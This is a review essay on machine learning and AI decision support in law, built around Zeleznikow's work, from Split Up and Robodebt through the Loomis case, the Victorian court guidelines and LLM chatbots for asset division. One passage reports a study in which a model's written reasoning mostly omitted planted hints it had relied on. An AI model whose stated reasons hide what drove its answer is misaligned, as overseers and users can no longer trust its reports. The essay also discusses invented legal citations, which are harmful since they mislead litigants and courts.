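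Bex and Prakken argue that a program's overall accuracy doesn't show how reliable its prediction is in a single case. To put numbers on their example, suppose a program is right in 80 cases out of 100. It gets all 60 clear cases right but only 20 of the 40 hard ones, so its prediction in a hard case is no better than a coin toss. A judge who wants to know whether a case is clear or hard has to study the facts, and by then no longer needs the prediction. Bex and Prakken also reject the comparison with a doctor who consults a program for recognising skin cancer. The doctor and the program perform the same task, and examination under a microscope can show which was right. A judge decides a case, while the program predicts what a judge would decide, so its prediction counts as correct if it matches the judge's decision, even when that decision is wrong.

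This is persuasive for verdicts such as guilty or not guilty, but less so for Split Up. Bex and Prakken leave out programs that predict a quantity, such as damages or the length of a sentence, and Split Up's 13 outputs, though technically categories, are points on a scale. The law does not settle the exact percentage, so a judge who wants to treat similar couples alike would find it useful to know what other judges have awarded, which no legal justification can supply. Bex and Prakken also limit their conclusion to judges and allow that other users may benefit, which could include a spouse preparing to negotiate.

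If the justification is what matters, a tribunal might not need the prediction. Zeleznikow describes a system for Australian refugee cases, EMBRACE, that comes close to this. Yearwood and Stranieri collected 200 generic arguments that tribunal members or applicants had used, but they did not let the program draw conclusions, because the subject was too politically sensitive. The arguments still helped generate documents giving the reasons for a decision.

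Bex and Prakken say in their companion paper that to find out whether a program's reasons are good, legal experts would have to rate them, as doctors once rated the advice of the medical program MYCIN. A further experiment would have to show that judges decide better with the explanations than without. Neither result follows from a high accuracy score. Split Up's trial with eight lawyers was a small attempt at the first experiment, but it did not test whether explanations improve judges' decisions.

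### The evidence Zeleznikow reviews

Zeleznikow reports work by Steging and colleagues (2021) in which models predicted accurately but on unsound grounds. The models had not learned all the conditions that defined the correct answer, and even a model that identified the relevant features could combine them wrongly.

The Australian age pension, which has two conditions, age and income, shows how this can happen. Suppose that of 100 past applicants, 60 were too young, 38 were old enough and poor enough, and two were old enough but too rich. A model that uses only age gets 98 of them right. This score does not show that the model ignores the income condition and will grant a pension to every rich applicant over 67.

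The study of the European Court of Human Rights by Medvedeva and colleagues raises the same doubt with real cases. Their program reached 65% accuracy using only the judges' surnames, compared with its best result of 75% using text, yet a surname is not a legal reason for a decision. The 75% may also overstate how well the program predicts. According to Bex and Prakken, it relied on parts of the Court's own decisions, in which the Court had chosen how to present the facts.

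One popular technique marks the words that most influenced a prediction. Branting and colleagues (2021) tried this on disputes over internet domain names, using a network that could predict the decisions. In Zeleznikow's account, 61 people who worked with the highlighted text were not demonstrably faster or more accurate. Branting and colleagues also built a system that learns from a small number of annotated decisions to label the legally relevant findings in others. Its labels could show a user which elements of a legal rule a case satisfies and which are missing, which is much closer to a legal justification than highlighting is. They left its use for explanation to later work, and Zeleznikow asks how accurate it would have to be before anyone could rely on it.

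The best result in Zeleznikow's review comes from Collenette and colleagues (2023), whose program for Article 6 of the Convention, the right to a fair trial, reached the correct outcome in 29 of 30 cases and was rated positively by lawyers. Zeleznikow lists it among systems that rely on machine learning, but it is better evidence for encoding the law by hand. The researchers used ANGELIC, a method for writing down the law of a field as a structure of arguments, so the program could explain its answers because people had put the reasons in. Zeleznikow concludes that there is little empirical evidence that machine learning systems can give useful explanations.

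### Hybrid systems

Such results further support the hybrid systems that Zeleznikow recommends in his 2022 paper on online dispute resolution. In a hybrid system, people can read the rules and look up the past cases, and machine learning fills in what the rules and cases don't settle.

Hybrids differ in how closely their reasons are tied to their answers. IKBALS III, an earlier system of Zeleznikow's, learned rules from cases by building decision trees, used the rules to retrieve relevant cases and cited those cases in its explanations. A decision tree is itself a set of readable rules, so the program could show the reasoning it had used. Split Up kept its reasons separate from the weights it learned, so its explanations are less faithful to how it reached its answers.

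*A decision-support system applied to Law* (Bouche-Pillon, Zarate and colleagues, 2026) describes a rule-based program that checks whether police may share data under EU law. When its rules lead to a conclusion, the program cites the legal provisions from which those rules came, so its reasons completely match its answer. When no rule applies, it prompts the user for the facts most likely to settle the question. It also records contradictions for an expert to resolve. A badly written rule would still produce a wrong answer, but a lawyer could find that rule.

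The researchers achieved this by using only legislation, not case law. The same design would help little with an Australian property dispute, where the Act leaves the weighing to the judge. A learned model simple enough to read may be better for such tasks. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin recommends such models for predicting reoffending and argues that they can be as accurate as opaque ones, although they may cost more to develop. Each of Split Up's arguments had only a few inputs, so a short table of weights might have replaced the network and let the wife see how much her housework counted.

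### Where Zeleznikow asks for no explanation

Zeleznikow writes in his review that in many areas of law enforcement, people value decision support highly but "explanation is not required", because humans, not software, decide to act. His examples are crime data mining and sentencing support. This remark is hard to reconcile with the rest of the review.

For much crime analysis this is reasonable. If a program links two burglaries, detectives can look for evidence, and a court will later judge that evidence, not the link. The remark also fits the sentencing information systems that Zeleznikow reviewed with Schild in 2008. These show a judge the range of past sentences for similar offences without recommending one, so there is little to explain beyond which cases are included.

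In Wisconsin, a defendant named Loomis objected that he could not check the accuracy of his COMPAS risk score because the company kept its method secret. He lost, though the state's Supreme Court held that a score may not be the determining factor in a prison sentence. Zeleznikow also cites Villasenor and Foggo (2019), who warn that such tools can deny defendants a meaningful chance to cross-examine or to learn the true reasons for a decision. A convicted defendant considering an appeal is the kind of losing party Atkinson and colleagues had in mind. Having a judge involved does not help much if the judge also sees only a number. The remark is best limited to tools that generate leads or summarise past cases, rather than risk scores.

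### Reasons written by a language model

Zeleznikow's review does not discuss explanations by large language models, so what follows extends his argument to that technology. Unlike Split Up, these models can write a fluent legal justification for the case at hand. Some public bodies already use them for this purpose. Metikoš and van Domselaar describe INACIA, a Brazilian system in which a language model classifies cases as grounded in law, not grounded in law or inconclusive, and then gives reasons for its choice.

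Such reasons may be good law without showing how the model reached its answer. Metikoš and van Domselaar treat this as part of the general problem of faithfulness, in a philosophical paper that tests no models. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic tested models for faithfulness by planting hints in questions and checking whether their written reasoning mentioned them. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in only about a quarter of the cases where it had relied on one. The questions were not legal and newer models may behave differently, but the result shows that written reasons can leave out what decided the answer.

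If Zeleznikow is right that judges also decide first and justify afterwards, a language model's reasons need not be disqualified because they were written after its prediction. A lawyer can check whether the model describes the statute correctly and whether the cases it cites exist. This check matters because language models sometimes invent references. But Split Up had the advantage that its developers fixed the warrants in advance with lawyers' help, whereas a language model writes new ones each time and can probably defend 50% as fluently as 65%. If it can justify either figure, its justification is not evidence that it chose the right one.

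A user can learn more by changing the facts. In the marriage with paid staff, the user could tell the model that the wife had done the housework herself, then check whether the predicted share changes and whether the reasons mention the new fact. If changing only the spouses' names changes the share, and the reasons don't mention the names, the reasons are not faithful.

Some researchers hope to design systems whose explanations reflect how they reached their answers. Hude (2025), in *Toward a Neuro-Symbolic Approach to Structure and Process International Tax Law*, proposes combining neural networks with logic-based systems, because language models are opaque and can answer the same question differently each time. The paper is a plan for a doctoral project and has no results yet. Users of such a system could follow every logical step, but if a language model had first extracted the facts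 from the documents, they would still have to check those facts against the documents.

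## Supporting people without replacing human decisions

Zeleznikow thinks that well-chosen data and good explanations make a prediction safer to use, but he does not conclude that a program may then decide the case. In his 2023 review, he writes that machine learning "can be very useful for decision support, but not for making decisions". He also calls for human review of all decisions, but does not specify three important details: who should carry out the review, what information they need and what they may change.

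### Why a person should decide

One reason for the rule is that a pattern in the data may be a coincidence. Zeleznikow draws on a 2020 article by Smith, who warns that large data sets contain a great many patterns. Zeleznikow adds that algorithms cannot effectively tell the useful ones from the accidental. Suppose a developer checks 1,000 irrelevant facts about past divorces, and each has a 5% chance of seeming related to the outcome by luck. About 50 will look important. The warning is a little too strong, because only two or three of those 50 will still look important when the developer checks them against fresh cases. But fresh cases are often scarce in law, and Split Up had only 103 cases in all. The argument also assumes that a human decision-maker can recognise a bad prediction, because otherwise a coincidence would do as much harm when the algorithm advises as when it decides.

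Biased data are another reason to support human decisions rather than replace them. But a judge who sees one score at a time cannot notice an error that appears only across thousands of defendants, so human review of single cases cannot replace statistical checks on the whole system.

Zeleznikow's remaining reason concerns justice more than accuracy. In a submission to the royal commission on Robodebt, he and his co-authors wrote that human discretion "is critical in a just society and must not be eliminated". If programs became accurate and unbiased, this would be the only reason left for the rule. That may happen soon. Australia's Chief Justice, Stephen Gageler, has predicted that within two years a language model trained on the law reports could come close to an individual judge's predictive ability, or surpass it.

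Zeleznikow gives little argument for keeping discretion in human hands. The Victorian Law Reform Commission gives a fuller one in *Judicial officer guidelines to support the safe use of AI*, a chapter of its October 2025 report on AI in the courts of Victoria, Australia. The Commission quotes the law professor Lyria Bennett Moses, who says a judge exercises judgment, which is different from predicting a result or producing text that resembles a ruling. The Commission also relies on the duty to give reasons, because having to write them makes a judge attend to the evidence and arguments.

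This holds even if judges decide first and justify afterwards, as Zeleznikow believes, because they can still change a decision they cannot justify. Litigants may also care that a person heard them. In a study from England and Wales that the Commission cites, judges thought a human judge was sometimes vital to giving people closure and a sense of dignity, though judges have a stake in that question.

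### Robodebt

Robodebt, which did not use machine learning, is a test of the rule. The Australian government's program took a person's yearly income from tax records, spread it evenly over 26 fortnights, and compared the result with what the person had reported to the welfare agency. Suppose a student earned $2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then lost the job and claimed benefits for the other half. Averaging gives $1,000 a fortnight, so the student would appear to have failed to report $1,000 in each of the 13 fortnights on benefits. The student would then have to prove otherwise or repay the alleged overpayment.

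In 2019 the government conceded in the Federal Court that it could not lawfully base a debt on averaging alone. Two years later the court found that the government had unlawfully claimed at least $1.7 billion from about 433,000 people. The royal commission, which reported in July 2023, called the scheme "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal".

In his review, written before that report, Zeleznikow blames the use of a computer system instead of people to make the check, but this is only part of the explanation. An official would have seen the mistake after asking the student for payslips, but would have approved the debt if instructed to accept averaging. The fault was in the rule, and lawyers could identify it without looking at individual cases. Government lawyers had warned in 2014 that averaging might not be lawful. Human review therefore took place when it was most useful,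 before the scheme began, and failed because officials went ahead anyway.

The submission that Zeleznikow co-wrote is also more permissive than his call for human review of all decisions. In it, the Australian Society for Computers and Law and the Allens Hub, a research centre at the University of New South Wales, saw value in automating the "easy, routine parts" of a decision so that people could concentrate on the discretionary ones. This division is sensible, but it would not have stopped Robodebt, because adding up someone's income takes no discretion and so would have counted as routine. Their warning that automation applies a bad law faster and to more people comes closer to describing the problem.

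In his review, Zeleznikow discusses the "Rules as Code" movement, which turns legislation into software. He asks, if a program wrongly tells someone they are ineligible for a welfare payment, how anyone will identify the mistake and who will be liable. For mass decisions like these, lawyers need to approve the rule in advance, and people who receive a wrong result need to be able to reach an official who can cancel it. Having an official glance at every decision letter would add much less.

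### Loomis and the weight of a score

The Robodebt program in effect made the decision, whereas in *State v. Loomis* (2016) a judge made it with a COMPAS risk score on file. Eric Loomis objected to the secrecy of the tool's method and argued that the score violated his right to an individualised sentence and improperly took gender into account. The Wisconsin Supreme Court rejected his appeal but required written warnings about the tool's limitations and barred judges from using a score as the "determinative factor" in choosing between prison and probation. The court was also concerned that many of the risk factors might correlate with race.

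These conditions resemble Zeleznikow's rule, though he reports the ruling without endorsing or criticising it. The conditions are hard to enforce. A judge might find four considerations for prison and four for probation, then see a high score and choose prison. The score was only one of nine considerations, but without it the defendant would have received probation. Whether it was "determinative" depends on which of these facts one emphasises. In Loomis's case, the trial judge said that the sentence would have been the same without the score. Nobody else could check this, and judges may not always know what swayed them.

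The warnings have a similar weakness, because they advise caution without indicating how far to discount a score. A judge who learns that a tool may overestimate the risk for some groups still does not know whether a particular defendant's "high" should be "medium". Researchers can measure a tool's influence by giving its advice in some cases and withholding it in others, as in the randomised trial of the Public Safety Assessment, but they cannot make that comparison for a single defendant.

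### The Victorian rule for judges

The Victorian Law Reform Commission reached almost the same rule as Zeleznikow. It recommended that guidelines for judicial officers "should prohibit the use of AI for judicial decision-making" (Recommendation 13) and should make clear that the ban does not extend to supportive uses (Recommendation 14). Every group it consulted favoured a ban. The Commission also suggested wording under which judges may not delegate their authority to AI and must continue to "turn their minds to the evidence and submissions".

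Zeleznikow and the Victorian Law Reform Commission differ mainly over predictions. The Commission explains that its ban may cover predictive analytics, because such tools affect human judgment more than legal research or proofreading tools do. If it does, a judge dividing a couple's property probably could not consult Split Up, although Zeleznikow would call its output decision support. The Commission also fears that systems which repeat past patterns could stop the common law from developing, the danger that *Brown* illustrates. Zeleznikow's position has the advantage of letting judges see what similar couples have received, but the Commission's is easier to enforce, because keeping a prediction away from a judge is simpler than establishing how much it influenced the decision.

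The Supreme Court of Victoria's guidelines for its own judges, issued on 14 May 2026, are narrower. Judges must not use generative AI for judicial decision-making. The ban does not expressly mention other kinds of AI, so it would not cover a neural network like Split Up's. However, the court's definition of AI includes systems that generate predictions, and judges would still need the court's approval to use such a network in a case. Permitted uses include summaries, chronologies, legal research and proofreading, none of which may replace reading or hearing the evidence. In the court's announcement, Chief Justice Richard Niall described AI as "an aid to, not a replacement of, judicial decision-making". New South Wales does not let judges use generative AI even to proofread a draft judgment.

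Such differences are unsurprising, because there is no sharp line between supporting a decision and making one. A summary that omits a witness can change a result, just as a prediction can. The Commission acknowledges that the distinction is hard to draw, and its reasons for the ban include automation bias, the tendency to defer to a computer's output.

### When review becomes a formality

The most serious objection to Zeleznikow's rule is that, because of automation bias, a person can formally make every decision while a program makes most of them in practice. An official who must review 100 files in an eight-hour day has less than five minutes for each. Agreeing with the program is quick and needs no explanation, but disagreeing takes time and exposes the official to blame if the program was right. A high rate of agreement does not prove that officials are deferring to the program, because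 officials who judged each file themselves would also usually agree with an accurate program.

The Commission would have judges verify all outputs of AI tools. A judge can check a summary or a citation against the documents. But no document shows that a wife should receive 65% of the property, so a judge can verify that figure only by working through the case. A judge who does so after seeing the figure may be drawn towards it. A court could ask judges to record a provisional view before they see a prediction, though neither Zeleznikow nor the Commission proposes this. The record would also show how often judges changed their minds.

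Another safeguard is to tell the people affected by a decision that AI was used, since they have the most reason to look for a mistake. The Victorian Law Reform Commission's *Principles to guide the safe use of AI in courts and tribunals*, another chapter of its report, recommends that courts notify people when AI materially influences a decision that significantly affects their rights, and give them enough information to understand the decision. Zeleznikow's rule does not require this. But the Commission does not recommend that individual judges disclose supportive uses of AI, so a litigant might never learn that a judge had relied on a faulty summary.

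### Self-represented litigants

Zeleznikow considers machine learning particularly suitable for self-represented litigants, who have no lawyer in their dispute. In *Can Artificial Intelligence and Online Dispute Resolution enhance efficiency and effectiveness in Courts*, a paper from about 2017, he cites research that found they make up between 17% and 93% of parties in Australia's federal courts and tribunals, depending on the type of case. In one Arizona county in 1999, at least one side had no lawyer in over 88% of domestic relations cases. Many self-represented litigants cannot afford a lawyer, though some choose not to have one.

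His argument is about negotiation and uses Roger Fisher and William Ury's idea of a BATNA, the "best alternative to a negotiated agreement". In a divorce, this is usually what a court would order. Someone who does not know it may accept an offer worse than the likely judgment or refuse a better one. A lawyer would normally supply an estimate, and Split Up was meant to give one to people without a lawyer. The Legal Services Commission of South Australia and a company called Portable have since developed Amica, which according to Zeleznikow emulates Split Up. In 2002 he claimed only that such systems would help community legal centres work more efficiently and advise more people, not that they would drastically improve access to justice.

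But his safeguard is weakest for these users, because a spouse who consults a prediction at home has to review it without a judge's knowledge of the law. Suppose a court would award a wife 60% of property worth $400,000, but a program predicts 45%. An offer of 50% would look generous to her, and accepting it would cost her $40,000. A lawyer might have questioned the prediction, but if no lawyer or court examines the agreement, nobody may ever discover the error.

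Zeleznikow acknowledges the danger in the 2022 paper, where he asks whether the legal concepts behind advisory tools are too difficult for amateurs and calls for vigilance so that self-represented litigants are not left with "second class" justice. He also wants such tools to show both the likely outcome and the best one, which are often different. This would help the wife see that she might get more than 45%, provided the program's range was correct.

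The comparison Surden recommends for judges also applies here. Many of these litigants would otherwise have no advice, or only the other spouse's account of the law, and an imperfect prediction may be better than that. But Zeleznikow's argument depends on people without lawyers reaching better agreements when they use Split Up, and the system's trial with eight lawyers did not measure this.

Zeleznikow describes a Dutch platform for separating couples, Rechtwijzer, which charged €100 for access and had an independent lawyer review the final agreement. Couples who could not agree could pay another €360 for a mediator. This is a much more concrete form of human review than anything in his general rule. Human review also costs money, and Rechtwijzer never became self-financing as its developers had hoped, for commercial reasons that Zeleznikow considers unrelated to its quality.

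### Language models and hand-coded cases

Zeleznikow does not discuss generative AI in his 2022 paper or 2023 review, and searches found no later statement by him on ChatGPT or other language models. But these models challenge some of the assumptions in his account, most clearly that someone must turn cases into structured data before a machine can use them, as experts and students did for Split Up. A language model reads the judgments directly, and users can describe their situation in their own words. It can also take in facts that no developer listed in advance, which makes the distinction between bounded and unbounded tasks less clear.

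*Enhancing Access to Justice via LLMs in the Field of Asset Division* (Giacalone, Hyder-Rahman and colleagues, 2025) describes CREA2, the second version of CREA, a European project on dividing assets after divorce or death. CREA2 covers six EU countries. The developers split each country's civil code into short passages and converted each passage into a list of numbers representing its meaning. When a user asks a question, the program finds the passages closest in meaning and a language model writes an answer from them, so nobody has to code a case by hand.

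A separate algorithm based on game theory, not the language model, proposes how to divide the assets. It uses the parties' own preferences, and they are free to reject its proposal. CREA2 is closer to Family Winner than to Split Up because it gives users legal information and a suggested trade but does not estimate what a judge would award. It therefore does not show that a language model can learn how judges weigh contributions and needs. For one to learn this, developers would still need suitable decided cases, even if a model could now read them in the students' place.

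The developers deliberately avoided predicting court outcomes because, they argue, outcomes are inherently variable and a claimant can enter only one side of the dispute. But they plan for the third version, CREA3, to show possible outcomes and their likelihood, based on similar past cases. That would bring back the prediction problem, and litigants would again be the first to review the output.

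Giacalone and colleagues tested the chatbot on 120 questions, ten for each combination of country and subject. GPT-4 wrote the questions, legal experts checked them, and GPT-4 graded the answers. One measure, "faithfulness", was the share of an answer's claims that the retrieved legal text supports. It ranged from 0.571 for divorce in Slovenia to 1.000 for both subjects in Lithuania, but with only ten questions per score, the differences between countries are not very reliable. The scores also come from a development version. For public use, the developers switched to GPT-3.5 Turbo and hid the step-by-step reasoning to make the program faster, though users still see the legal sources. Both models are now old, and current ones would probably do better.

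One of the developers' own examples shows the kind of mistake users would have to catch. When asked whether Italy and Lithuania treat the same property as personal in a marriage, the chatbot answered yes, and the developers present this as correct. But the Lithuanian article it retrieved lists intellectual property rights, which the Italian one does not mention. The answer also included property owned before the marriage, which was not in the Italian passage. A lawyer comparing the two articles would see that the "yes" needed qualifying, but a spouse looking for reassurance might not read past it.

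### Invented citations

Language models can also invent legal authorities, a mistake Split Up could not make. The Centre for the Future of the Legal Profession's *GenAI Fake Law and Fallout Report* (2025) draws on 520 cases with official records of suspected or confirmed use of generative AI in material for a court or tribunal. Self-represented litigants account for over 78% of the Australian cases. That figure includes legitimate use, and courts may notice AI more readily in these litigants' papers, so it does not show that 78% of them misuse AI or that they misuse it more often than lawyers. Early Canadian survey data reported by Slaw, an online legal magazine, suggest that people without lawyers are generally cautious about ChatGPT because of its reputation for inaccuracy.

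Even so, the cases are relevant to Zeleznikow's reliance on human review. Anyone with access to a legal database can check whether a case exists, which is far easier than judging whether 45% is a fair prediction. Legg, McNamara and Alimardani (2025), in *The Promise and the Peril of the Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence in Litigation*, report that both lawyers and self-represented litigants have failed to check. They attribute the failures partly to automation bias and to "verification drift", in which people gradually become less careful about checking. Legal training evidently does not prevent either. The paper considers education, certification, sanctions and prohibition as remedies.

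Judges may end up reviewing the AI's work, as an Australian family case shows. The Solicitors Journal's *Does AI Help Or Hinder Litigants-in-Person in the Family Court?* describes *Helmold & Mariya (No 2)*, in which a father representing himself acknowledged using AI to help write his appeal papers, which cited cases that did not exist. The appeal court reminded litigants of their duty not to mislead it and warned that uploading family documents to a public model could breach the Family Law Act and waive legal privilege. The father's mistakes came to light because he had filed them in court. No judge would check the same invented cases if a parent relied on them at home to accept an offer.
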